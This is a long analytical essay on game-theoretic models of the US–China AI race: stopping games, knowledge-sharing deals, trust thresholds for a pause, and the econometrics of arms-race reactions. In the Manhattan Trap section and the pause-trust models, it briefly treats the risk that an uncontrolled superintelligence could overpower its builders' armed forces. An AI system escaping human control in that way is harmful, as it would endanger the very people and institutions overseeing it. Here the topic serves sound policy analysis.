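A country that cares about its relative position need not respond to what its rival does. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) define a country's security as its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its rival's capability. They use this formula to argue that AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries neglect safety to avoid falling behind.

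Their formula has no cost of building AI, so on its own it would justify unlimited spending. Suppose that the rivalry coefficient is 0.8 and that a capability of *m* costs 0.005m². Country *i*'s payoff is then:

m_i − 0.8m_j − 0.005m_i²

An extra unit of capability adds 1 to the payoff and costs about 0.01*m_i*. The country therefore keeps building until *m_i* is 100. The rival's capability, *m_j*, lowers the payoff but does not affect this choice, so the country builds 100 units whether its rival has 0, 20 or 200.

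If both countries hold the same amount, *m*, each gets 0.2m − 0.005m², which is highest when *m* is 20. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second:

| | B builds 20 | B builds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds 20** | 2, 2 | −62, 34 |
| **A builds 100** | 34, −62 | −30, −30 |

Each country does better by building 100 whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of −30 when they could have had 2. Each also spends 50 on its AI instead of 2, and neither gets ahead. Rivalry can therefore waste resources even when neither country responds to the other's spending. The reaction coefficient here is zero, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that the competition was harmless.

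The reason for the spending is also ambiguous. The first two terms of the payoff equal 0.2m_i + 0.8(m_i − m_j), which could mean that the country values AI a little for its own sake and a lead over its rival much more. It would then build only 20 if it stopped caring about the lead. Alternatively, AI could be worth 1 per unit at home, perhaps because of economic growth, and the rival's AI could be a threat. The country would then build 100 even if it had no rival. Both interpretations predict the same spending, and under both, the two countries would gain from a joint limit.

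Subtracting a small term, 0.005(m_i − m_j)², from the payoff restores the reaction. Each additional unit of lead is then worth less than the one before, and each additional unit of shortfall hurts more, so a country that falls behind has a stronger reason to build. Each country's best choice becomes 50 + 0.5m_j, so it would cut from 100 to 90 if its rival cut to 80. But both still settle at 100 and get −30, so the waste is the same as without the reaction.

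### Agreements that enforce themselves

The lack of an endpoint can make restraint easier, because countries can always punish cheating later. Two countries might, for example, play the game in the table every year and agree to build 20 each. If either one cheats, both build 100 from then on. A country that cheats gains 32 in the first year, since it gets 34 instead of 2, but loses 32 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.95, those later losses are worth 32 × 19 = 608 today. A country would have to cheat undetected for 14 years to profit.

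This calculation treats each year as a fresh start, but a country could keep the knowledge it gains from a year of secret research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, therefore models two states whose stocks of AI knowledge grow over time. In each period, a state can pay 1 to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. A state benefits more from knowledge that its rival lacks.

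One state develops *transformative AI* at some unknown level of knowledge. This breakthrough changes the strategic situation and ends the game. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss. The race may last a very long time, but it is not endless. Stafford and Trager call it a "Perpetual Race" when both states do research until one makes this breakthrough.

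In the model, the states can sometimes avoid a race with a self-enforcing deal. The laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets new knowledge without paying for it, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

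The deal may work only at certain gaps between the leader and the laggard, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, the deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

In that example, the laggard would never give up without a deal. A discovery is worth at least 0.45 per period to it, or 0.45 × 19 = 8.55 in total. Each period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, so it is worth at least 3.42, while it costs 1 plus an expected 0.25 from accidents. When knowledge is worth much less, a distant laggard drops out without a deal.

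Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's penalty from 4 per period to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it has less to fear from a race. Removing the prize from their example gives the same result, because the leader would gain 0.45 per period by withholding one discovery and lose only 0.25 to the laggard's accidents. A sharing deal would therefore be harder to sustain in an endless competition, unless accidents did enough harm to give the leader another reason to cooperate.

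Paying the laggard to stay out of the race may be less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. Payments let the gap grow until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will resume research earlier, and a leader that foresees that response may never start paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race.

Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can sometimes survive without inspections, even though the leader cannot observe the laggard's research. For example, secret research may not be worth its cost if transformative AI is a long way off.

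Stafford and Trager's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. The first American and Soviet drafts focused on stopping the spread of weapons. After other states objected, the superpowers added promises of access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance, also helps countries run their nuclear facilities safely. But Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that civilian nuclear assistance made some states more likely to pursue weapons, and a historian who doubts that the United States saw the treaty as an exchange of technology for restraint.

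An AI version of this deal would require the United States to give China useful AI technology in return for China abandoning its most advanced research, but American export controls restrict China's access to chips.

### From firms to states

Most perpetual-race models describe firms, and several of their assumptions fit states poorly.

A firm that keeps losing money eventually closes, but a government can raise taxes or borrow and may continue a rivalry for decades. A state's lead may therefore be less secure than a firm's. But unequal resources can also outweigh the effect of the gap. In the earlier example based on Rasmusen's model, if the two countries are even in the final year and effort costs A half as much as it costs B, A would spend twice as much as B and get four times the effort. A would have a 45% chance of moving ahead and a 5% chance of falling behind.

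**Diminishing returns.** Rasmusen applies the model to arms races by treating the lead as a country's chance of winning any war that broke out, and the benefit as the influence this brings, but warns that the model's predictions fail if extra weapons stop adding power, as happens once a country has enough warheads. Stafford and Trager expect this limit to matter less for AI, because new technology keeps creating new capabilities. If so, the leader in AI has reason to keep spending for longer than the leader in a missile race.

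States, unlike most firms, can attack a rival's data centers, and entrenched leadership may give the lagging state a reason to do so. Suppose a country loses 4 units of value each year it is behind and discounts the future at 5% a year. If it expects to catch up at a hazard rate of 0.5 per year, its expected loss is 4/0.55, or about 7. If it expects to stay behind forever, the loss is 4/0.05 = 80. A strike that restored parity at a loss of 30 would look worthwhile in the second case but not in the first. Entrenched leadership, the outcome that Breitmoser and colleagues observed most often, might therefore be dangerous between states even if it is peaceful in a market.

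How hard a follower tries depends partly on what it can learn from the leader, including through espionage and leaks. Piazza and Zheng (2019), in *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, assume that innovation becomes more expensive for followers the further behind they are, because they cannot freely use the leader's patented knowledge. In their model, leaders therefore innovate to widen the gap. Secrecy and export controls could have the same effect between states.

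Leaks work in the other direction. If the United States gains six months on China each year through its own research, but leaks erase half of the total gap by the end of each year, its lead will settle at six months, and it will have to keep spending to maintain that lead. This is a perpetual race in which neither country becomes entrenched, and it seems a plausible description of AI if designs continue to spread as quickly as they have so far.

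Leaks don't necessarily discourage investment. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, players gained extra knowledge from a rival's research only if they were also investing, and they invested more after a round in which they gained some. A country likewise needs its own researchers and computers to use what it copies. But leaks would weaken the sharing deal that Stafford and Trager propose, because a laggard that can steal the leader's discoveries has less reason to give up its own research in exchange for them.

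## The stopping view: states would halt if they trusted rivals to halt

A competition with no natural finish can still end if both sides choose to stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why rivals who would both like to stop might not. They model a stopping game between two firms and note that it may also apply to states such as the United States and China.

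### How the game works

Each firm develops its technology at a fixed speed until it stops. At one unit a year, its technology level equals the number of years it has spent developing. Each firm chooses only when to stop. Stopping is permanent because rebuilding the teams and infrastructure might cost too much. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. Its profit rises with its own technology level and falls with its rival's.

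While either firm is still developing, a disaster may occur that would end both firms' profits forever. The hazard rate depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it never falls as that technology improves. It is as if there were a threshold at an unknown level of technology, and the first firm to cross it caused the disaster. A firm that stops alone is still in danger because its rival may cross the threshold, so the danger ends only when both have stopped.

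The model predicts when the pursuit of more advanced AI would end, which the other models either assume or leave out. It does not predict how much a state will spend each year, because it treats a developer as either going at full speed or having stopped.

### The stopping rule

Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to follow. If it stops now, with a yearly profit of π and a discount rate of *r*, its future profits are worth π/r. If it goes on for a short time, *dt*, it earns π*dt* in the meantime and survives with probability 1 − λ*dt*, where λ is the hazard rate. Its profit also grows by a proportion *G dt*, where *G* is the proportional gain from further development. The total value of going on is then:

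π dt + (1 − r dt)(1 − λ dt)(1 + G dt)π/r ≈ (π/r)[1 + (G − λ)dt]

The firm should therefore continue as long as *G* is greater than λ. If another year of development would raise its profit by 15% and carry a 10% risk of disaster, it should continue. The discount rate doesn't affect this decision, because the profit the firm earns while it continues makes up for the delay.

For a worked example, let firm *i*'s proportional gain be

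G = 0.3 − 0.02t_i + 0.005t_j

where *t_i* is its own technology level and *t_j* is its rival's. Let the hazard rate be 0.01*t*, where *t* is the higher of the two levels. Each advance is worth less than the one before, but a more advanced rival makes further progress slightly more valuable. The formula is meant only for the range used here, up to about 12. At much higher levels, it would have better technology reduce a firm's profit, which the model rules out.

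If the rival stays at zero, the firm stops at level 10, where 0.3 − 0.02t = 0.01t. If both firms are at the same level, the gain is 0.3 − 0.015t, which equals the hazard rate at level 12.

Two rivals that can see each other will stop by 12 at the latest. If both are still developing at that point and A stops, B sees this immediately, finds that its own gain no longer exceeds the hazard, and stops too. If A goes on, the risk outweighs the gain even in A's best case, where B stands still. A therefore stops, and B reasons in the same way. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced technology always ends up between the level at which a firm would stop if its rival were stuck at zero and the level at which two equal rivals would stop. The upper limit also holds with more than two firms.

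If firm A stopped early, at 6, firm B would still go on to 11, and each further unit A continued would delay B's stop by only a sixth of a unit. Stopping early would reduce A's profit and add little safety, so both firms go on to 12 unless a rival's progress is extremely damaging. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the rewards for being ahead are steep, one firm stops first and the other goes further.

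Even a successful stop can come late. In the worked example, the chance of a disaster is 39% by the time the technology reaches 10 and 51% by the time it reaches 12, so rivalry adds 12 percentage points. The firms accept these odds because they can lose only their own profits, but a government might care about more. If it considered a disaster twice as bad as losing all the benefits of its AI, the hazard would count double, and two equal rivals would stop by about 8.6, with a 31% chance of disaster.

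### When news travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to disaster. The news is conclusive, but a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival stopped recently or not at all.

In the numerical example, the hazard rate is 1 per unit of time, which can be read as a year. If both firms stop, each firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, they are worth about 1.2 times. If one firm stops and its rival never notices, the future profits of the firm that stopped are worth about 0.7 times. Each firm would therefore much rather both stopped than both raced, but it would rather race than stop alone.

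Racing forever is then self-enforcing if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. The threshold is this long because a joint stop is worth so much more than racing that a firm gains by stopping first even if the chance of the news arriving in time is only about 5%, after discounting. With a lower hazard rate or less patient firms, the news would have to arrive sooner for stopping first to be worthwhile.

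Faster news does not remove the problem entirely, because each firm would still prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has. Economists call this a *war of attrition*. It can lead firms to develop the technology past the point where they would have stopped if they could see each other clearly. But if news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. A firm that holds out gains only a little extra profit before its rival learns that it has stopped, while the danger to both keeps growing.

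### A rival that may never stop

The results change again if a firm suspects that its rival is a type that will never stop. Let *trust* be the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational. Two rational firms can stop together, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it hears the news.

When trust is low, racing forever is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing forever and stopping together are equilibria, but neither firm is willing to go first. When trust is high, going first becomes worthwhile, so the firms can no longer be certain to race forever. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same numerical example:

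| Average delay before a rival notices a stop | Racing is the only equilibrium if trust is below | Certain racing is ruled out if trust is above | Result if trust is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% | Racing or stopping together |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% | Racing only |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% | Racing only |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% | One can stop first and the other follow |

At 8% trust, a joint stop becomes impossible when the time it takes to learn whether a rival has stopped falls from four years to two, and it becomes possible again only after a much larger cut. This is because faster news has two opposite effects. It makes waiting to see whether the rival stops more tempting, and a joint stop fails if everyone waits. Against a rational rival, stopping together is worth 10, while waiting is worth 5.5 if the news takes two years and 8.1 if it takes six months. But faster news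 also makes stopping first less dangerous, raising its value against a rational rival from 3.2 to 6.3. At intermediate delays, news arrives fast enough to tempt both firms to wait but too slowly for either to stop first.

High trust does not guarantee a stop. With a six-month delay and 8% trust, the probability that two rational firms race forever could be as high as 97%. At 20% trust, the maximum falls to 12%.

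The trust levels in the table are low because the stakes in the example are extreme, and they are not estimates for real governments. The finding about detection is more likely to apply to real governments. Satellites or inspectors that gradually reveal whether a rival has complied could weaken an agreement to stop on a common date, unless they work quickly enough for one side to stop first.

### How much trust does a pause need?

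Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply a simpler game to states. They argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. They start from two assumptions that they attribute to people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and care above all about survival. They do not defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should not want to race.

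If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, a rival would have reason to attack the project's data centers before it succeeded. A decisive advantage would also require AI to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. An uncontrolled system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten the country that built it too. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

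In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. A state that builds alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival will also hold back is above one ninth. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

Another of their examples is less reassuring. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% confident that China would too, compared with 11% in the first example. Both examples are trust dilemmas, so knowing that a situation is a trust dilemma isn't enough to judge how easy an agreement would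 be.

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* derives the type of game from the risk. Suppose that winning the race is worth *W*, losing it costs *W*, and a loss of control costs both sides *D*. If neither side builds, nothing changes. If *q* is the probability that the winner loses control, a state that builds alone expects:

(1 − q)W − qD

Building is the better choice whatever the rival does if *q*, the chance of losing control, is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from losing control. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Above that cutoff, it is a stag hunt. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10%. If the two are equally large, it is 50%.

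The essay is a reply to writers such as Hunter Ash, who argues that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act. A state that held back could not retaliate against one that secretly built a well-controlled system, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the risk of disaster is well above 50%. The essay answers that the cutoff does not depend on how bad it is to lose. That is correct, but the amount of trust required does depend on it. If both sides have an equal chance of winning when both build, pausing is the better choice only when the probability that the rival pauses is above (1 − q)W/(qD). With *D* at nine times *W*, this gives:

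| Risk of losing control | Trust needed for a pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough |
| 11% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

If losing the race were three times as bad as winning is good, the trust needed at a 20% risk would rise from 44% to 62%. Ash's worry therefore makes the pause harder to reach, but it doesn't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk. A government that put it at 5% would build regardless of what its rival did. A rival that put it at 20% would be willing in principle to pause, but would also build once it understood the first government's view.

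### Pausing and starting again

A state that halts its AI program can usually restart it, since it may keep the chips, the data centers and the researchers. The assumption in *Racing to Ruin* that stopping is permanent therefore fits states poorly. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same economists, drops this assumption. In its model, each firm can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. Existing AI can therefore remain dangerous during a pause, until safety research catches up.

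The firms can either *pace* themselves, developing no faster than safety research, or race at full speed. Suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30% a year. Suppose also that safety research advances half as fast as full-speed development, and that the hazard rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If the firms start level, each one's profit grows at 20% a year when both race and at 10% when both pace. Racing is then worth the danger only if the hazard rate is below 10% a year.

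Below 10%, joint pacing cannot last. Between 10% and 25%, pacing and racing are both equilibria, although both firms would be better off pacing. Above 25%, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. If safety research advanced at 80% of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 4% and 10%. So faster safety progress favors restraint in this model, whereas safety research could backfire in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of risky deployment.

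The ability to restart also helps enforce an agreement. Between the two cutoffs, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. This threat would be empty if stopping were permanent.

It works less well if firms can hide their progress. In an extension of the model, a firm's newest AI stays secret until it is deployed after a fixed delay, so a cheat can build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 30%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the following limits:

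| Hazard rate when AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | None |
| 11% | 4 months |
| 15% | 22 months |
| 20% | 4.6 years |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

Shorter delays never hurt in this version, which has no type of state that always races. So the effect of better monitoring depends on whether each side mainly fears that a rational rival will cheat secretly or doubts that its rival would ever stop.

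### Would states play this game?

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide a superintelligence project. With current methods, the project would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could add evidence. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such systems across many smaller sites or with much less computing power.

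It is also easier to see a data center than to know what it is doing. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of a tradeoff between transparency and security. An inspection must reveal enough to show that a state is complying without exposing its other military secrets. The tradeoff is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is already used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general fits that description, so Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI as a whole to fail. They think a limit on superintelligence alone is more promising, because a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI and nobody depends on superintelligence yet.

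Such a limit would leave most AI investment untouched. Companies could keep building data centers to run existing models, just as the firms in *Racing to Ruin* keep earning profits after they stop. High spending on AI is therefore weak evidence that either government would refuse to stop at some higher level of capability. But a government would also have to be able to stop its own companies, and these models assume that it can.

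A more basic objection is that a state may value dominance above safety. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, and their conclusion need not hold for a government that wants to rule others. In the stopping rule, a desire for dominance acts like a larger gain from development. If that desire raised the 0.3 in the worked example to 0.35, two equal rivals would stop by 14 instead of 12, and the chance of disaster would rise from 51% to 62%. In the essay's model, if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and the risk is low enough, both sides prefer a race to a joint pause, so trusting each other would not lead them to stop.

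### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks, but none of their reported agreements limited how far either would develop the technology. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two sides also began a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November.

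In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work in practice.

The November pledge restricts how armed forces use AI but not how advanced the AI may become, so both countries could keep it and still race to superintelligence. It is therefore not a stopping rule, which would need a level of capability or risk at which development ends and some way for each government to see that the other had stopped.

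The September measures are closer to what the stopping models require. News of accidents could lead both governments to raise their estimates of the hazard, and a dialogue could show whether those estimates agree. But an incident channel carries only reports of what has gone wrong, so a government that heard nothing through it would not know whether its rival had stopped, been lucky or kept an accident secret.

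## Does one state's AI spending respond to another's?

No agreement between Washington and Beijing prevents either from spending more on AI in response to the other. Whether they do so is a statistical question. Economists have studied the same question about military budgets for decades, and the problems they encountered are worse for AI.

### How to test for a reaction

Richardson's equations describe continuous change, but governments publish budgets once a year. Economists therefore estimate a yearly version:

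change in x = ky − ax + g + cz + e

On the right side, *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels in the previous year. The control variable, *z*, has effect *c* and is often national income, because a country that grows richer can buy more arms whatever its rival does. The error term, *e*, covers everything else that affected A's arms that year.

With the values from the earlier example (*k* = 0.3, *a* = 0.4, *g* = 10) and no control, a country that held 80 units last year while its rival held 100 adds 30 − 32 + 10 = 8 units this year. If the rival had held 120, the country would have added 14. An analyst works backwards from the record of both countries' arms to the coefficients that best reproduce it.

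Researchers use a *Granger test* to check whether one series' past values improve the prediction of another. Here, the rival's past spending improves the prediction if the estimate of *k* is further from zero than chance would explain. They report a p-value, the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if the rival's past spending did not help. By convention, they call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

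A significant result does not establish cause. For example, orders for cooling equipment may predict a country's spending on chips because companies buy both for the same data centers. Smith and Dunne (2010), in *Military expenditure and granger causality*, add that the results are very sensitive to the analyst's choice of control variables, number of past years and period, and may not hold for other periods or countries.

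The choice of measure can also affect the result. Analysts often use the logarithm of military spending or its share of national income. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement error could make existing findings about military spending unreliable. If a test finds no reaction, states may not be reacting to each other, or the analyst may have chosen the wrong measure or time lag.

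### The record for military spending

Evidence for stable Richardson equations is limited, and India and Pakistan long looked like the exception. Their military spending in constant dollars fitted an action-reaction process from 1962 to 1997, but Smith reports that the relationship seems to have stopped holding afterward, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. *Revisiting Arms Race between India and Pakistan* (Amir-ud-Din, Sajjad and Aziz, 2020) describes the causal relationship between the two budgets as asymmetric.

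In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, Dunne and Smith (2007) conclude that theory gives little reason to expect constant reaction coefficients, which measure how strongly one state's spending responds to another's, and that the evidence largely supports this. They also warn against studying two countries in isolation from the wider strategic situation. Both points apply to AI, because the technology changes every year and the American and Chinese governments also watch Europe, Japan and Taiwan.

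A *panel study* follows many countries over the same years, which gives far more observations than a single pair can. In *Determining Military Expenditures*, Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2008) used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. For 103 of them, mostly outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact, they could separate the military spending of hostile rivals from that of all the countries that affect a nation's security, mostly neighbors. When this wider group spent 10% more, a country's military spending as a share of its income was about 1% higher. A 10% increase by its rivals made almost no additional difference.

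These averages conceal large differences. When Dunne and colleagues let 35 countries each have their own response to rivals, they got the following results:

| Estimated response to rivals' spending | Significant | Not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 countries | 12 countries |
| Negative | 5 countries | 10 countries |

India's response was positive but not statistically significant, while Pakistan's was negative and significant. With at most 16 years of data per country, none of these estimates is reliable. An earlier study by two of the same economists found a clear response to rivals using different data. In the newer data, a clear positive response appears only among the poorest countries. Among the richest, spending mainly followed large events such as the Cold War and the crises over Iraq.

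*Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures* (Yesilyurt and Elhorst, 2017) compared several possible networks of countries that respond to each other's military spending, using data on 144 countries from 1993 to 2007. In the main data, a network that linked only enemies had almost no support. The best-supported network linked countries that share a land or sea border, and also linked the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to each other and to every other country. This network allows for a reaction between the United States and China, which share no border.

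In that network, a 10% rise in the other countries' military share of income was associated with a rise of about 2.4% in a country's own share in the same year. The others' spending in the previous year made no significant difference. This pattern is odd if countries were reacting to each other's spending, since governments usually set their budgets before the year begins. Governments may have anticipated their neighbors' plans, or a new danger may have alarmed the whole region. The model controls for shocks that hit every country in a given year, but not for those confined to one region.

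Economists can better estimate whether one country's spending affects another's by studying changes that the other country did not cause. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) does this for the United States and 13 NATO allies. When American military spending rose unexpectedly by one percentage point of national output, the allies raised theirs by 0.1 to 0.2 points over the next four years and then returned to their earlier path. One country's spending can therefore affect its allies' spending, but allies may respond because Washington presses them to, a reason that would not apply to a rival.

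### Why growth curves cannot identify the cause

Economists face an *identification problem* when different explanations predict the same data. Take two countries that each spend 10 on AI in the first year. Any of the following rules would make both spend 14, 19.6, 27.4 and 38.4 in the next four years:

| Explanation | Each country's spending this year |
|---|---|
| Reaction | 0.8 times its own spending last year plus 0.6 times its rival's |
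| Domestic causes | 1.4 times its own spending last year |
| Shared cause | In proportion to the computing power that a dollar buys, which grows by 40% a year |

Since the two countries spend the same amount as each other every year, the data show only that the two coefficients in the reaction rule add up to 1.4. They could be 0.8 and 0.6, or 1.4 and zero. The data also couldn't separate the coefficients if one country always spent a fifth as much as the other.

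The shared cause could also be a technical breakthrough that makes AI more useful everywhere, or a third country that alarms both states. AI spending almost certainly has some shared cause, because American and Chinese companies read the same research and depend on many of the same suppliers.

Only the irregularities in spending help to tell the explanations apart. If a budget dispute cut American spending for a year and Chinese spending then dipped too, that would be some evidence that China responds to American spending. But a short record contains few such episodes.

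China published its national AI plan in 2017, so an analyst might have ten annual budgets since then, which give nine yearly changes. The analyst has to estimate a constant and four coefficients, for the country's own past spending, its rival's past spending, national income and the price of computing. Estimating five numbers from nine observations leaves four degrees of freedom. If the analyst allows for reactions that take two years, there are eight observations and seven numbers to estimate, which leaves one.

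The similarity of the two series makes this much worse. If the two countries' past spending were uncorrelated, nine observations might estimate a true reaction coefficient of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1. If the correlation is instead 0.98, which is plausible for two budgets that are both growing quickly, the standard error rises about fivefold, to 0.5. Even if the estimate were exactly 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.1 to 1.7, which includes both no reaction and a runaway race. Reducing the standard error to 0.15, just enough to detect the reaction, would take about a century of annual budgets, and the coefficient is very unlikely to stay constant for that long.

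Data on research papers go back further than data on budgets and show the same ambiguity. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) counts English-language AI papers up to 2018. American output grew by about 11% a year. Chinese output grew by about 34% a year until it matched American output in 2008 or 2009, and by about 8% a year after that.

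Ish and colleagues found no clear sign that the two countries had begun to compete. Competition could explain why a country would catch up quickly and then match its rival's pace, but they suggest that something else, such as the number of journals that accept AI papers, may have limited both countries. The two research communities seemed closely linked and seemed to develop largely independently of relations between their governments. The data cover only one full year after China's 2017 plan, which is probably too soon for new research money to have produced many papers.

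### The nearest test on AI

The closest thing to a Granger test of the AI competition, *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025), also uses publications. It takes the annual shares of AI papers from China, the United States, the European Union and India. There are 12 directed pairs in which one share could help predict another, with 26 annual observations for each pair.

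Two links were significant at the 5% level. The past American share helped predict China's (p = 0.017), and the past European share helped predict the American one (p = 0.039). The link from China to the United States was just short of significance (p = 0.061).

These results are weaker than they look because Hung ran 12 tests. If no country's share helped to predict another's and the tests were independent, at least two would still come out significant about 12% of the time. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0042, and none of the links is significant at that level.

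Shares also create false links, because they must add up to 100%. Imagine a world in which China and the United States publish the same number of papers every year, while India's output doubles. The table shows two possible starting points:

| China's share | US share | India's share | China's share next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 42% |

China starts with the same share in both cases, but its share the next year is higher where the American share is higher. The American share therefore helps to predict China's, although neither country is responding to the other, only because the American and Chinese shares together determine how much is left for India. Hung acknowledges this problem and treats the results as a source of hypotheses.

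China's share rose from 5% in 2000 to 29% in 2010, fell to 17% in 2015 and reached 36% in 2025. Hung found that the trends for China, the EU and India all changed most sharply in 2012, at about the time of the breakthrough in deep learning, the method behind most current AI. The timing is consistent with a shared technical cause but doesn't prove one. A single equation for all 26 years may therefore be averaging over two different periods.

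Publications are a poor measure of spending. A company that spends billions on a model may publish little about it, and a government can fund thousands of papers for the price of one large data center. A clear link between the two countries' papers could arise because scientists follow each other's ideas, even if their governments' budgets change independently.

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) avoids shares by comparing the number of joint papers and citations between countries with the number expected in random networks of the same size. By this measure, the United States and China have been drifting apart since the 2000s, even though the raw number of joint papers and citations has grown. This is evidence about cooperation, not about whether one country's effort drives the other's. But because the separation began well before the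 recent disputes over chips, a simple comparison of the years before and after a dispute could mistake an old trend for a response.

### Responses to particular events

An *event study* looks for a change just after a dated event, before slower causes such as economic growth have had much time to act. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studied four American measures: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which supported domestic chipmaking, and the chip export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

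Jin and colleagues counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to use or change it. Around the four events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project in the series associated with China and by 0.012 in the American series. The difference was largest around the export controls, which directly limited access to advanced chips. Jin and colleagues also compared these projects with unrelated software to check whether Chinese developers had become more active in general.

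After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted toward methods that need less computing power, relative to American researchers. Together with the forks, this suggests that China responded to American policy by changing how it develops AI. Someone who looked only for a rise in Chinese spending could miss this response.

The evidence on forks has weaknesses. Jin and colleagues infer a developer's country from the time of day and assign 18 of the 24 hours to China, so the Chinese series probably includes many Europeans and some Americans. The baseline for each event is the week before it. For the controls of October 7, 2022, that week was China's National Day holiday, so activity would have picked up afterward anyway, although the comparison with unrelated software should remove much of this effect. Since the developers mostly decide for themselves what to copy, their behavior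 is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do with its budget.

China's 2017 AI plan offers only limited evidence on whether one government's spending responds to another's. The plan alarmed many Americans, but Diehl and Lambach's history shows that Washington took few concrete steps at first. AI itself had advanced by the time the American AI Initiative followed in 2019, so it is hard to know how much of that policy was a reply to China.

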